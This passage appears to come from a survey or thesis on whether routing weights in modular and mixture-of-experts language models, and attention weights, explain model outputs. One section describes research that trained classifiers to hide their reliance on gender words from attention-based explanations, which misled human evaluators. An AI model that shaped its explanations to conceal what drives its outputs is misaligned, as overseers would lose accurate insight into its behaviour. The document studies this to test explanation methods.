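The second example in the figure is about a taxi, and the response has to name two places, Finches Bed and Breakfast and a restaurant called Ask. The selector correctly focuses on the taxi module but also gives noticeable weight to hotel and restaurant. Madotto and colleagues describe these as skills "not directly relevant to the task". They attribute the extra weight to the words "hotel" and "restaurant" in the dialogue and to the two names needed in the response.

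This explanation makes two claims, one about what triggers the selector and one about what the decoders need. The first would be fairly easy to test with the kind of scoring that *RouterInterp* uses for experts in language models. A language model reads a description of when the router picks an expert, predicts the routing on new examples, and is scored on its accuracy. For the taxi case, the important examples would be dialogues that mention a hotel when the response doesn't need to name one. If the hotel weight rises there too, the word alone is probably enough to trigger it.

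If the decoders need help with the names, the extra weights on the hotel and restaurant modules may be useful. The hotel module has trained on many responses that name guesthouses, and the restaurant module on many that name restaurants. Blending them with the taxi module might be a good way to write about a journey between a guesthouse and a restaurant. The domain label would still be only taxi, so a real contribution from the other modules would look like a mistake.

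The names may also have come from the copy mechanism, which Madotto and colleagues took from *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017), a paper on summarising news articles. At each step, the mechanism gives a weight $p_{\text{gen}}$, between 0 and 1, to generating a word from the vocabulary, and the remaining weight to copying one from the input. A word's overall probability is $p_{\text{gen}}$ times its probability from the vocabulary, plus $1 - p_{\text{gen}}$ times the total attention on its appearances in the input. Suppose $p_{\text{gen}}$ is 0.2, the vocabulary gives "finches" a probability of 0.01, and the word's one appearance in the dialogue has an attention weight of 0.9. Generation contributes 0.002 to the probability and copying contributes 0.72, so the system would write the name correctly even if no decoder had ever learned it.

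The hotel module may still contribute when the system copies a word. In See and colleagues' design, the decoder's internal state affects both $p_{\text{gen}}$ and the attention over the input, so the hotel module's parameters could help the blended decoder find the right word to copy. A developer could record $p_{\text{gen}}$ at the two names to see whether the system copied them, but this would not show how much the hotel module helped, because parameter mixing leaves no separate contributions to measure.

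### A missed skill and a fluent response

In the third example, the selector fails to focus on the right skill, but the response is fluent and relevant. Madotto and colleagues think this is most likely because the answer is simple and generic.

Generic replies are common in this kind of data. In Eric and colleagues' counts for MultiWOZ 2.1, about 27% of the tags on the assistant's replies are for greetings, goodbyes, welcomes or asking whether the user needs anything else. If almost any of the thirteen decoders could write a particular reply, the choice of decoder doesn't explain that reply.

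The favoured module may also have learned the missing skill from its own training examples, in which case its name is too narrow. The shared layers may be able to generate the response with little contribution from any particular decoder. Or the right module may have mattered despite its small weight, like the SQL module with a weight of 0.1 in the margin example. Removing the favoured module would have different effects in these cases, but they are all compatible with the same heat map.

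The missed skill is also the hardest of these cases to notice once the system is deployed. Madotto and colleagues could identify it because they had a label for the response, but new conversations have no labels. Users, like the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, would therefore have no way to notice it.

### Replacing the learned weights with the labels

Madotto and colleagues also measured how the weights affect performance. They ran one version with the skill labels in place of the selector's output (gold weights) and trained another without the label loss. The table gives means and standard deviations over three training runs. Entity F1 measures how well the names, times and other details in a response match those in the reference. For the two accuracy figures, a command is correct only if it matches the reference exactly.

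| Version | Entity F1 | SQL accuracy (%) | Booking accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer, no skill modules | 36.91 ± 1.24 | 61.96 ± 3.95 | 46.51 ± 5.46 |
| Parameter mixing without the label loss | 38.50 ± 1.15 | 61.47 ± 0.15 | 52.61 ± 0.56 |
| Output mixing with the label loss | 40.36 ± 1.39 | 69.39 ± 1.05 | 52.15 ± 2.22 |
| Parameter mixing with the label loss | 42.26 ± 2.39 | 71.1 ± 0.47 | 56.31 ± 0.46 |
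| Parameter mixing with gold weights | 46.36 ± 0.92 | 73.41 ± 0.59 | 56.18 ± 1.55 |

Gold weights raised entity F1 by 4.1 points and SQL accuracy by 2.3 points but made no real difference to booking accuracy. The gain in SQL accuracy is large compared with the variation between runs. The gain in entity F1 is less certain because it is under twice the standard deviation of the version with learned weights. Although entity F1 rose overall, it fell in five of the nine domains for which Madotto and colleagues report it. In hotels, for example, it dropped from 46.40 to 44.47.

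The thesis attributes the gap mainly to errors in the learned weights, and puts the selector's error rate at 2%. How much these errors could affect the results depends on whether the 2% refers to responses or to individual labels. If 2% of responses had the wrong weights, they could lower an average over responses by at most 2 points, which is less than the gap in entity F1. If 2% of individual labels were wrong, and the errors were independent, about 23% of responses would have at least one error among their thirteen labels, so the selector could affect the results much more.

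Gold weights also change responses for which the selector was right. If a response requires SQL and train, the labels give the two modules equal weight, whereas the selector might have given them 0.90 and 0.10. The labels also come from the reference response, so they contain information that the system wouldn't normally have. In the conversation about leaving the hotel, they would indicate that the crowdworker asked a question rather than making a booking. Some of the improvement may therefore come from knowing which of several reasonable responses the crowdworker chose.

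Correct weights also don't guarantee a correct answer. Even with gold weights, more than a quarter of SQL commands and 44% of booking commands failed to match the reference. Many were probably near misses, since the SQL commands scored 93.81 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap in short sequences of words. But a plot of the weights can highlight all the correct skills even when the command searches for the wrong thing.

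The commands can also improve without better weights. Madotto and colleagues built a version that keeps the learned weights but passes the input through the same layer six times. Its SQL accuracy was 74.83%, higher than the single-pass version achieved with gold weights.

Removing the label loss lowered entity F1 from 42.26 to 38.50 and SQL accuracy from 71.1% to 61.47%, about the level of the ordinary Transformer. Madotto and colleagues take this as confirmation that prior knowledge about skills helps the system select and combine decoders. But the label loss also trains the encoder, because the selector computes its scores from the encoder's output. An encoder that has learned to recognise hotel requests could improve any decoder, so some of the benefit may not depend on having separate modules. Adding the same label loss to the ordinary Transformer would show how much of the benefit comes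 from this extra training.

### What makes the system interpretable

Madotto and colleagues can reasonably call the system interpretable in one sense, because the label loss ties each named weight to examples of its skill. A developer who sees BOOK highlighted in a conversation about the weather knows that something is probably wrong with the selector. Setting the weights by hand also changed the responses in ways that mostly fitted the names of the chosen skills, which is evidence that the heat map alone can't provide.

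The case for using the plots to explain individual responses is weaker. Madotto and colleagues describe patterns in a few published examples and others they examined, but don't count how often each occurs. If the selector misses the right skill mainly in goodbyes, the plots could still be useful for database commands, but if it also misses the right skill in commands, a developer could look for the fault in the wrong module. Comparing more plots with the labels would show how common the mismatches are, but not which decoder supplied the ability to write a response.

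The version with output mixing would have been easier to investigate because its decoders have separate outputs, but it was less accurate than the version with parameter mixing, by 1.7 points on SQL and 4.2 points on booking.

Another system in Madotto's thesis picks one module for each response instead of blending several. It adds a small set of parameters, called an adapter, to a language model for each of 37 domains, and trains each adapter only on its own domain while the original model stays fixed. For a new request, the system measures how well each adapter predicts the words of the request and uses the best one to write the response. In complete dialogues it picked the right adapter 95.44% of the time. If it picks the hotel adapter, no other adapter contributes to the response. But the original language model also contributes, and the choice of adapter doesn't show how much of the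 response that model could have written by itself.

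## Do the weighted modules have capabilities that can be named?

A high weight on a module called "hotel" can explain a response only if the module has an ability that fits the name. Developers often name modules after their training data, so the name may not describe what the module learned. Researchers disagree about whether each of the unnamed experts in large language models has one function or many.

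### Adapters named after their training tasks

In *AdapterFusion*, Pfeiffer, Kamath and colleagues (2020) trained a separate adapter for BERT on each of 16 language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They then froze the adapters and trained a fusion layer for each target task to weight all 16 adapters at every layer of the model. The table compares a task's own adapter with the fused system on five of the tasks.

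| Task | What the model decides | Accuracy with own adapter only (%) | Accuracy with fusion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 84.32 | 84.28 |
| QQP | Whether two questions ask the same thing | 90.59 | 90.71 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 85.16 | 90.29 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 71.04 | 76.82 |
| CB | Whether one sentence follows from another | 86.07 | 92.14 |

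On MNLI and QQP, fusion improved scores by almost nothing and tended to put most weight on the task's own adapter. On the other three tasks, which have small training sets, it improved scores by five or six points and often put heavy weight on the MNLI and QQP adapters. Both the weights and the gains are therefore consistent with fusion helping small tasks by using adapters trained on other tasks.

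The adapters' names explain some of this borrowing better than others. RTE and CB pose the same kind of problem as MNLI, so an adapter trained on MNLI should be useful for them. But the fusion layer also put weight on the QQP adapter for film reviews, and spotting duplicate questions isn't an obvious part of judging a review. MNLI and QQP have the largest training sets of the 16 tasks, so their adapters may have learned better general representations of sentences. Retraining the MNLI adapter on only a few thousand examples would help separate the two explanations. If the fusion layer still favoured that adapter for RTE, the kind of task would probably matter more than the amount of data.

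In BERT's twelfth and last layer, the weights were spread over more adapters. Pfeiffer and colleagues suggest this is because adapters in earlier layers pass their output to another frozen layer, while the last ones act more like an extension of the final classifier. The outputs of the last adapters may therefore be harder to compare. An adapter's name could describe its role well in layer 7 but poorly in layer 12.

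### Debiasing adapters with weights near zero

In *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion*, Kumar, Lesota and colleagues (2023) trained one adapter to predict people's occupations from their biographies and another to remove information about their gender. They froze both and trained a fusion layer to combine them. To measure how much information about gender remained, they trained a new classifier to predict gender from the model's final vector. An accuracy of 50% would mean the classifier could only guess.

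The occupation adapter received weights close to 1, and the debiasing adapter received weights just above 0. Yet the classifier's accuracy fell from 67.80% with the occupation adapter alone to 58.93% with the fused system, while accuracy on occupations stayed at about 84.8%. A reader who concluded from the plot that the model did almost no debiasing would therefore be wrong. On a dataset of tweets, accuracy at predicting race labels derived from dialect fell from 95.89% to 73.54%.

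Bias fell, but this doesn't show that the debiasing adapter reduced it. The adapter may have done so because its outputs are large, like those of the SQL module that decided the margin example with a weight of only 0.1. Or gender information may occupy such a small part of the final vector that a small contribution can cancel it.

The fusion layer could also have done the debiasing, because Kumar and colleagues trained it on both objectives. In AdapterFusion, this layer multiplies each adapter's output by another trained matrix before weighting it. If the debiasing system does the same, that matrix could remove information about gender from the occupation adapter's output. The ability to debias would then be in the fusion layer, and the plot has no bar for that layer.

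Kumar and colleagues also trained a single adapter on both objectives, which left the gender classifier with an accuracy of 60.94%. But that version had 4.4 million trainable parameters, compared with 24.8 million for the fused system, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the debiasing adapter. A better control would be to train the fusion layer on both objectives with only the occupation adapter available. If bias fell just as far, the debiasing adapter would be unnecessary.

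Kumar and colleagues list the three biographies with the highest weights on the debiasing adapter. They are about healthy eating, a group of dental practices and research on international relations. Nothing in the excerpts suggests that these biographies needed more debiasing than others.

### Learned skills without names

Ponti, Sordoni and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Modular Skills in Multitask Learning*, let training decide which skills each task uses. Their system learns a matrix with a row for each task and a column for each skill. If $z_{ij}$ is the entry for task $i$ and skill $j$, the parameters for the task are

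$$\theta_i = \theta_0 + \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{ik}}\,\phi_j$$

where $\theta_0$ is the shared base model and $\phi_j$ is the parameters of skill $j$. This is parameter mixing, but the entries don't compete as softmax weights do, so a task can switch on any number of skills. After training on 120 language tasks, nearly every entry was extremely close to 0 or 1. A plot of the matrix is therefore much easier to read than a heat map with many intermediate shades.

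It is harder to tell what the skills are. In a version with four skills, the task of recognising grammatical sentences used skill 1. RTE, MRPC, a sentiment task and a task about what pronouns refer to all used skill 2. MNLI and QQP used both. The names "grammar" for skill 1 and "meaning" for skill 2 don't quite fit, because QQP used both skills and MRPC used only skill 2, though both tasks ask whether two pieces of text mean the same thing. Even without names, the matrix is useful for showing which tasks share parameters. But every input of a task gets the same row, so the matrix can't explain why the model handled two inputs from the same task differently.

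Ponti and colleagues also tested their method in BabyAI, a simulated grid world whose designers built each level from known skills, such as picking up objects or unlocking doors. One version of the system used the designers' list of skills for each level, and another learned its own allocation of the same number of skills. The version that learned its allocation needed fewer attempts to reach a 99% success rate. The skills a person would name were therefore not the most useful division for training, so we shouldn't expect a network to find them without labels.

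On the language tasks, the learned allocation also beat one based on human knowledge, averaging 56.9 on new tasks compared with 43.0. This is weaker evidence, because the human allocation was crude. It sorted tasks into four broad types, such as classification or question answering, gave each task the single skill for its type, and did worse than sharing one skill among all the tasks.

### Routing among task-specific LoRA modules

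A LoRA module stores a change to one of a model's large matrices as the product of two much smaller ones. *LoRA-Mixer* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) combined LoRA modules trained on different tasks, including medical questions, school mathematics and programming. The router, which sets the weights, favoured the modules relevant to each task when it was trained with the paper's own loss, but its weights were nearly even on every task when it was trained with only the usual loss, which encourages equal use of the modules.

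The way developers train the router can therefore affect whether the plot shows a specialized module in use. It isn't clear which part of the new loss made the difference. Li and colleagues say one term discourages flat weights, but the printed formula would encourage them.

The specialised weights helped most when the router had little training data. With 2,000 examples, the new loss raised average accuracy over seven tasks from 77.29% to 79.26%. With 4,000 or more, the gap was under half a percentage point, and at 4,000 the usual loss did slightly better. If the usual loss still gave even weights at those sizes, the system performed about as well without singling out the module that matched the task.

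As with the adapters in Madotto's thesis, the base model may supply much of the ability. LLaMA3-8B solved 57.92% of the mathematics problems by itself and 65.53% with LoRA-Mixer.

A module's capabilities also depend on its base model. Li and colleagues moved the parameters they had trained for Mistral-7B into LLaMA3-8B without further training. Accuracy on the mathematics problems rose to only 59.13%, much less than with modules trained for LLaMA3-8B. The name "mathematics" therefore describes a module together with a particular base model.

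### The same experts across exam subjects

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the common expectation that the experts in a language model divide the work by subject, with some experts for law and others for biology. They studied three open models: OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which have 64 experts in each layer, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into nine domains and listed the experts with the highest average weights in each domain.

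Wang, Xu and colleagues compared the lists of experts for two domains by dividing the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of eight that share seven experts would score 7/9, or 0.78. The average score was about 0.87 in all three models, so the lists for different domains were nearly the same. They call the experts that consistently rank near the top a "standing committee". In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four experts received 70.5% of the total weight.

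These experts may serve a general function. Words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" regularly activated committee members, whereas technical terms activated different experts in different contexts. In each of the three layers the researchers highlighted, switching off the committee in that layer alone cut DeepSeek-V2-Lite's exam accuracy from 39% to between 3% and 12%. The researchers didn't compare this with switching off other experts. A high weight on a committee member is therefore compatible with an important contribution, but it is almost no help in telling whether the question concerned law or biology.

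Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded the weights at the last token of each question by default. Exam questions in the same format often end similarly, so some of the overlap may come from the format. Their results on web text support this possibility. They list committees for 14 layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on text in ten languages, with 28 members in total. Eight of these were also on the exam committee for the same layer, well above the one or so expected by chance, but most of the members changed with the kind of text.

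### Routing follows the model's internal state

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, offer a simple explanation for which tokens share experts. A typical router's scores are $Ph$, where $P$ is its matrix and $h$ is the token's hidden state, the vector that represents it inside the model. For any two tokens,

$$\lVert Ph_i-Ph_j\rVert \le \lVert P\rVert\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert$$

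so tokens with very similar hidden states must get similar scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a tighter version that focuses on the main directions in which the states vary, and their measurements on five models fit it.

Very different hidden states can also get similar scores. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the router uses only the first. The states (1, 0) and (1, 5) then get the same scores, even though they are far apart. The measurements also include some very different states with similar scores. The paper's abstract calls similarity of hidden states "necessary and sufficient" for similar use of experts, but the evidence supports only "sufficient".

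Experts can still have nameable jobs under this account. If the hidden states of hotel requests are close together, the router will send them to similar experts, and a researcher may find an expert that handles hotels. But the router's choices can be no easier to name than the hidden states. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the router sent the word "apple" to mostly the same experts in the first layer whether the text was about daily life or programming. The overlap shrank in later layers, where the hidden state depends more on the context.

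Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick then looked for finer distinctions within mathematics. They took solutions by 60 reasoning models to 30 competition problems and compared the experts that three mixture-of-experts models used on these texts. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together accounted for 80% of the routing. Solutions to the same problem by different reasoning models overlapped by about 60%, roughly as much as solutions to different problems by the same reasoning model. An overlap of 60% means that two lists of 20 experts share 15. Different solutions to the same problem by the same reasoning model overlapped much more.

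Which experts were used therefore depended about as much on how a solution was written as on which problem it solved. All the texts were mathematical, so the experts could still distinguish mathematics from law. But the result is evidence against giving them more specific names, such as an expert for a particular kind of problem.

A model can also use different experts for reading a question and answering it. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated the same experts while the model was reading, but the active experts diverged once it began to answer the question. Weights recorded at the end of a question, as in the committee study, could miss such a change. But that study didn't include gpt-oss-20b, and Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found no comparable convergence in a model without the same structured reasoning, so this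 may not explain the committees.

### One expert for many unrelated topics

An expert could do a recognisable job on each input even if no single name covers all of its jobs. *RouterInterp* proposes that experts specialise in collections of narrow, mostly unrelated topics. It explains routing with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates a model's internal state into a small number of active features, each ideally with one meaning. For each expert, the researchers took the 20 features that best predicted the routing and sorted their descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning.

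An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. If an expert covered one coherent topic, they would all fall into one group, and choosing groups at random would give about 16.6. The features of an expert therefore had something in common but were closer to a random collection than to a single topic. For example, one expert responded to both programming directives and "spices and herbs".

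*RouterInterp* gives two reasons why training might produce such combinations. First, topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other, whereas closely related topics would compete for the same parameters at the same time. Second, training usually rewards equal use of the experts, so if a small batch covers only a few topics, the router has to spread each topic over many experts.

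An expert with many topics makes it easy to read a weight in the wrong direction. Suppose the router chooses an expert for 60% of Spanish tokens and 10% of other tokens, and that Spanish makes up 2% of the text. A researcher could fairly report that the expert prefers Spanish. But Spanish accounts for only

$$\frac{0.6\times0.02}{0.6\times0.02+0.1\times0.98}\approx 11\%$$

of the tokens it processes. If the plot labels it "Spanish", the label will be wrong for nearly nine tokens in ten.

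Two topics that look unrelated to us may need the same operation. For example, programming directives and lists of spices might both require the model to continue a list in a fixed format, although nobody has shown that the expert does this. *RouterInterp* leaves this possibility open. If it is true, a name for the operation might be simpler than a list of the topics.

### Evidence for experts with specific jobs

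Herbst and colleagues are more optimistic. They agree that experts don't specialise in broad subjects, but argue that experts often do specific tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting documents. As part of their evidence, they tested how well a simple classifier could recognise each of 58 concepts from the activity of a few neurons. The classifier often needed only one neuron in mixture-of-experts models, but usually needed more in models without experts. The effect was strongest in models that use a small fraction of their experts at a time.

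The comparison favours mixture-of-experts models in one respect, because Herbst and colleagues tried every expert in every layer and kept the best result for each concept. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, which gives 1,024 candidates, whereas a model without experts has only one candidate per layer. Herbst and colleagues also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it. These choices help find the clearest representation of a concept, but they make it harder to say how clearly a typical expert represents one.

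Even if each neuron in an expert has one clear meaning, the expert as a whole may not. It could contain one neuron for LaTeX brackets, another for spices and thousands more for other things, but the weight in the plot applies to the whole expert.

Herbst and colleagues also studied whole experts. They had a language model describe each expert from the passages where its weighted output was largest, then scored the descriptions on new examples, much as *RouterInterp* does. They report scores above 0.8 for most experts. *RouterInterp* applied their method and got average scores of only 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, compared with 0.49 and 0.60 for its own method.

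Both papers use F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true cases found, but Herbst and colleagues' test was easier. Half of their examples activated the expert, so always answering "yes" would score 0.67. In *RouterInterp*, only 15% did, so the same strategy would score 0.26. Herbst and colleagues also drew their examples from the passages where the expert was most active, and accepted rougher matches.

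Both results can therefore be right. An expert might have its largest outputs on LaTeX brackets while the router also sends it tokens from many other topics. The name "closing LaTeX brackets" would then describe the expert's strongest activity well, but not most of the tokens it processes. As part of an explanation of a particular response, the name is more credible at tokens where the expert's output is large.

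### What to name instead of a single expert

*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) starts from the features and identifies which experts dominate them. It used about a million features, and in every layer more than half of them had exactly one dominant expert. This is compatible with *RouterInterp*, which addresses the opposite question, because each feature can belong mainly to one expert while each expert has many features. If a layer had 128 experts, half a million features would come to about 4,000 per expert, so knowing the expert would still leave thousands of possible features.

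An explanation might therefore be more specific if it named both the expert and the feature active at the time, such as "expert 5, on a hotel name" instead of "expert 5". This helps only if the researcher can identify the feature, and the router's weight doesn't identify it.

Combinations of experts could also be easier to name than single experts. Suppose one expert handles hotels and chess, and another handles hotels and chemistry. We can't identify the topic from either weight alone, but if both experts are active, the likely topic is hotels. *RouterInterp* suggests studying the set of experts active at a token, or the path a token takes through experts in successive layers. gpt-oss-20b uses four of its 32 experts in each layer, which gives 35,960 possible sets per layer and about 1.3 billion combinations over two layers. Because there are far more combinations than experts, a path could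 have one meaning even when every expert on it has several.

Paths are also hard to name because there are so many of them. Over enough layers, almost every token might take its own path, and a path that occurs only once can't be given a general name. Researchers would have to group similar paths and check that the names predict routing on new text. Even if the names did, researchers still wouldn't know whether forcing the model along a path produces the named behaviour.

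## Tests that alter the weights: the debate over attention as explanation

Even a module with an accurate name may have contributed little to a particular answer. One way to find out is to change the weights and see whether the answer changes. In 2019, researchers devised several such tests for attention over words and drew conflicting conclusions. Most of these tests have a counterpart for modules, and by 2026 researchers had run some of them on mixture-of-experts models.

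### Weights compared with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that classify texts, answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of these networks encoded the text with an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the whole text before the model computes any attention weights. If the attention weights show which words mattered, they should roughly agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared them with two such measures. The first is the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. The second is how much the prediction changes when the word is removed.

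They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. On film reviews from IMDb, the average correlation between weights and gradients was 0.37, so the rankings agreed on roughly two pairs in three. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, the average was about 0.1.

The correlation depended heavily on the encoder. Jain and Wallace also trained networks that process each word separately, so a word's vector contains nothing about its neighbours. In those networks the correlation was about 0.65 on both datasets. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to arise because the LSTM mixes information between words.

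Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither measure is a ground truth, and that a long list of irrelevant words could add noise to τ. But noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and deletion, which was higher than the correlation between the weights and deletion on every dataset but one.

### Shuffled weights and very different weights

Jain and Wallace then altered the weights of trained networks. For each text, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times, left the word vectors as they were, and took the median change in the prediction. One negative film review had a large weight on "waste", but shuffling its weights moved the predicted probability by a median of only 0.006. Many other predictions also barely moved, even when one word had most of the weight. The main exception was diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, where shuffling often overturned a positive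 diagnosis. Jain and Wallace suspect that those predictions depend on a few telltale words.

Jain and Wallace next searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the predicted probability within 0.01 of its original value. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, they found weights close to that maximum. In the film review, the emphasis moved from "waste" to "was" and the prediction stayed the same. They argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so a heat map of either set of weights would be misleading.

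The search shows that the prediction doesn't depend on this exact set of weights. The network never produced the second set, so the search doesn't show that the network used "was". Jain and Wallace concede that the network's attention mechanism might be very unlikely to produce that set, and that a text can have several good explanations.

### Weights set to zero

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set chosen attention weights to zero and rescaled the others to sum to one. Their networks predicted review ratings and the topics of Yahoo Answers questions. The words stayed in the input, so the encoder could still carry information from a zeroed position to others. The test therefore measures the importance of the vectors that attention mixes, not of the original words.

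Zeroing the largest weight usually changed the output more than zeroing a random one. In 7.6% to 12.2% of cases, depending on the dataset, zeroing the largest weight changed the predicted class and zeroing the random one did not. The reverse happened in at most about 3% of cases. But in at least 84% of cases neither changed the class, so the largest weight was seldom decisive.

Serrano and Smith also zeroed weights from the largest down until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared this ranking by size with a ranking by gradient, which orders the weights by how strongly the decision responds to each one. For every network with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the weight ranking did. In networks without an encoder, the weights did about as well as the gradients, or better.

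### Uniform weights and a trained adversary

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them, then chose new weights for each text separately. An IMDb review has 179 words on average, and the network reduces them to one number, so we should expect many sets of weights to give the same number. They also argue that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

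Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained the same network with equal weights on every word. On two news datasets, F1 fell by less than 0.01. They dropped these datasets, reasoning that weights the network doesn't need can't explain its predictions. On the diabetes data, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

They also trained an adversary, a second network that copies the first one's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. Unlike the earlier search, the adversary must do this for all texts with a single set of parameters. On IMDb, one adversary reached an average divergence of 0.405 and an F1 of 0.906, slightly above the original network's 0.902. Very different weights were therefore possible, though the search for each text had found more extreme ones. Some variation is normal, since networks that differed only in their random initialisation produced quite different weights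 on notes about patients without diabetes.

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the weights contained useful information by imposing them on a simpler network that processes each word separately. The table gives F1 scores. SST is a collection of sentences from film reviews, and the anemia task is to distinguish acute from chronic cases.

| Network | Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
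|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM | Equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple | Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple | Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple | Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple | Taken from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the LSTM's weights than with its own, so the LSTM's weights identify useful words. It did much worse with the adversary's weights on three of the four datasets. But the IMDb adversary in this test classified reviews as well as the original network, with an F1 of 0.905. A network can therefore classify well even when its weights don't reliably identify the useful words. The diagnostic measures whether the weights help a different network, which is weaker evidence about how the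 LSTM reached its answer.

Tutek and Šnajder doubt that the adversary shows much about whether attention weights explain a prediction. Because it has to copy the first network's predictions, including the mistakes, training may lead it to learn the same patterns in the data and so arrive at similar weights. When its weights do differ, we need to know which explanations are plausible for the text to tell whether those weights are misleading or a legitimate alternative.

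### Weights trained to mislead

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained networks to hide the words they relied on. They chose a set $I$ of forbidden words and added a penalty to the training loss:

$$R=-\lambda\log\Bigl(1-\sum_{t\in I}\alpha_t\Bigr)$$

The penalty is zero when the forbidden words have no weight and grows without limit as their total weight approaches one.

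In one task, an LSTM classified biographies as those of surgeons or other physicians. Pruthi and colleagues had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so gender was a useful clue. After ordinary training, the network put 50.3% of its attention weight on words that reveal gender. With the penalty, this fell below 0.01%, while accuracy went from 96.4% to 96.7%. A network given no gender words reached only 93.3%, so the one trained with the penalty was evidently still using them.

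Three graduate students then looked at biographies with the heavily weighted words highlighted. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the original network's predictions and none of the manipulated network's. They also rated how well the highlighting captured the factors behind the predictions on a scale from 1 to 4, giving the original network 3.00 and the manipulated one 2.67. Three people is a very small sample, but they agreed almost perfectly.

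The networks had two ways of using words that received almost no attention. In a second task, identifying gender from pronouns, Pruthi and colleagues set the pronouns' attention weights to exactly zero after training. The LSTM still classified over 99% of texts correctly, because it had copied the information to neighbouring positions. The accuracy of a network without an encoder fell to about 50%. It couldn't copy information between positions, so it had learned longer vectors for the pronouns, which offset their tiny weights. Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector would detect the longer vectors but not the copied information.

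When the forbidden words were an entire film review, next to an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia, training the networks to hide their use of those words greatly reduced the accuracy of the two smaller ones, while BERT's stayed near 91%.

### Later work on word attention

Several later papers tried to make the weights more faithful. Tutek and Šnajder trained LSTMs to keep the vector at each position close to the word there, and report that this makes the weights more credible as explanations. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, multiplied each weighted vector by a score that depends on the word but not its context. They tested this with five encoders, including BERT, by deleting the top-ranked word and counting how often the prediction changed. One version of the method raised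 the figure from 11.7% to 14.0% when they ranked words by weight times gradient. It lowered the figure from 8.4% to 7.3% when they ranked words by weight alone, so it did not make the plain weights a better guide in this test.

In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) trained attention to match the words that annotators had marked as expressing a sentiment, which is close to what Madotto and colleagues did with skill labels. Performance rose by four to eight points. Zhong and colleagues tested faithfulness separately by masking each word to find the one that most affected the network's confidence, then checking where that word ranked by attention weight. They report that training on the annotations made the weights faithful by this measure. Training on skill labels might likewise teach a selector to favour the modules that affect the model's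 output most, but a match between the weights and the labels wouldn't show that it had.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, compared the methods mathematically for a network with one attention layer. If that layer has a single attention head, the gradient for word $t$ is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f=\alpha_t\Bigl[W_v^\top W_\ell^\top+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,W_\ell\bigl(v_t-\textstyle\sum_s\alpha_s v_s\bigr)W_k^\top q\Bigr]$$

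where $e_t$ is the word's input vector, $v_t$ is the vector that the layer mixes, and $W_\ell$ turns the mix into a prediction. The matrices $W_v$ and $W_k$ and the vector $q$ help compute the vectors and their scores, and $d$ is the length of $q$. The first term in the bracket is the effect of changing the word's content, and the second is the effect of shifting the weights. The second term contains the gap between one vector and the whole mix, which also determines the effect of removing a module.

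The weight multiplies the whole bracket, which helps explain why weights and gradients often correlate. But the entries in the bracket can be negative or close to zero, and the weight doesn't show this. Lopardo and colleagues derive a similar result for LIME, a method that deletes random sets of words and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. If $W_\ell v_t$ is zero, even a large weight has no influence on the word's LIME score. They conclude that gradients and LIME give more useful insights than the weights alone. Their proofs cover only one layer, and they warn that approximation errors could build up in deeper networks.

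Lopardo and colleagues found no definitive theoretical support for either side of the debate. They also cite a 2022 review in which Bibal and colleagues argue that the answer depends heavily on the task. Still, there is good reason to distrust weights as a ranking of input words when an encoder has mixed those words, and training can clearly make the weights misleading. How far to trust the weights of an ordinary network on a particular task remains an empirical question.

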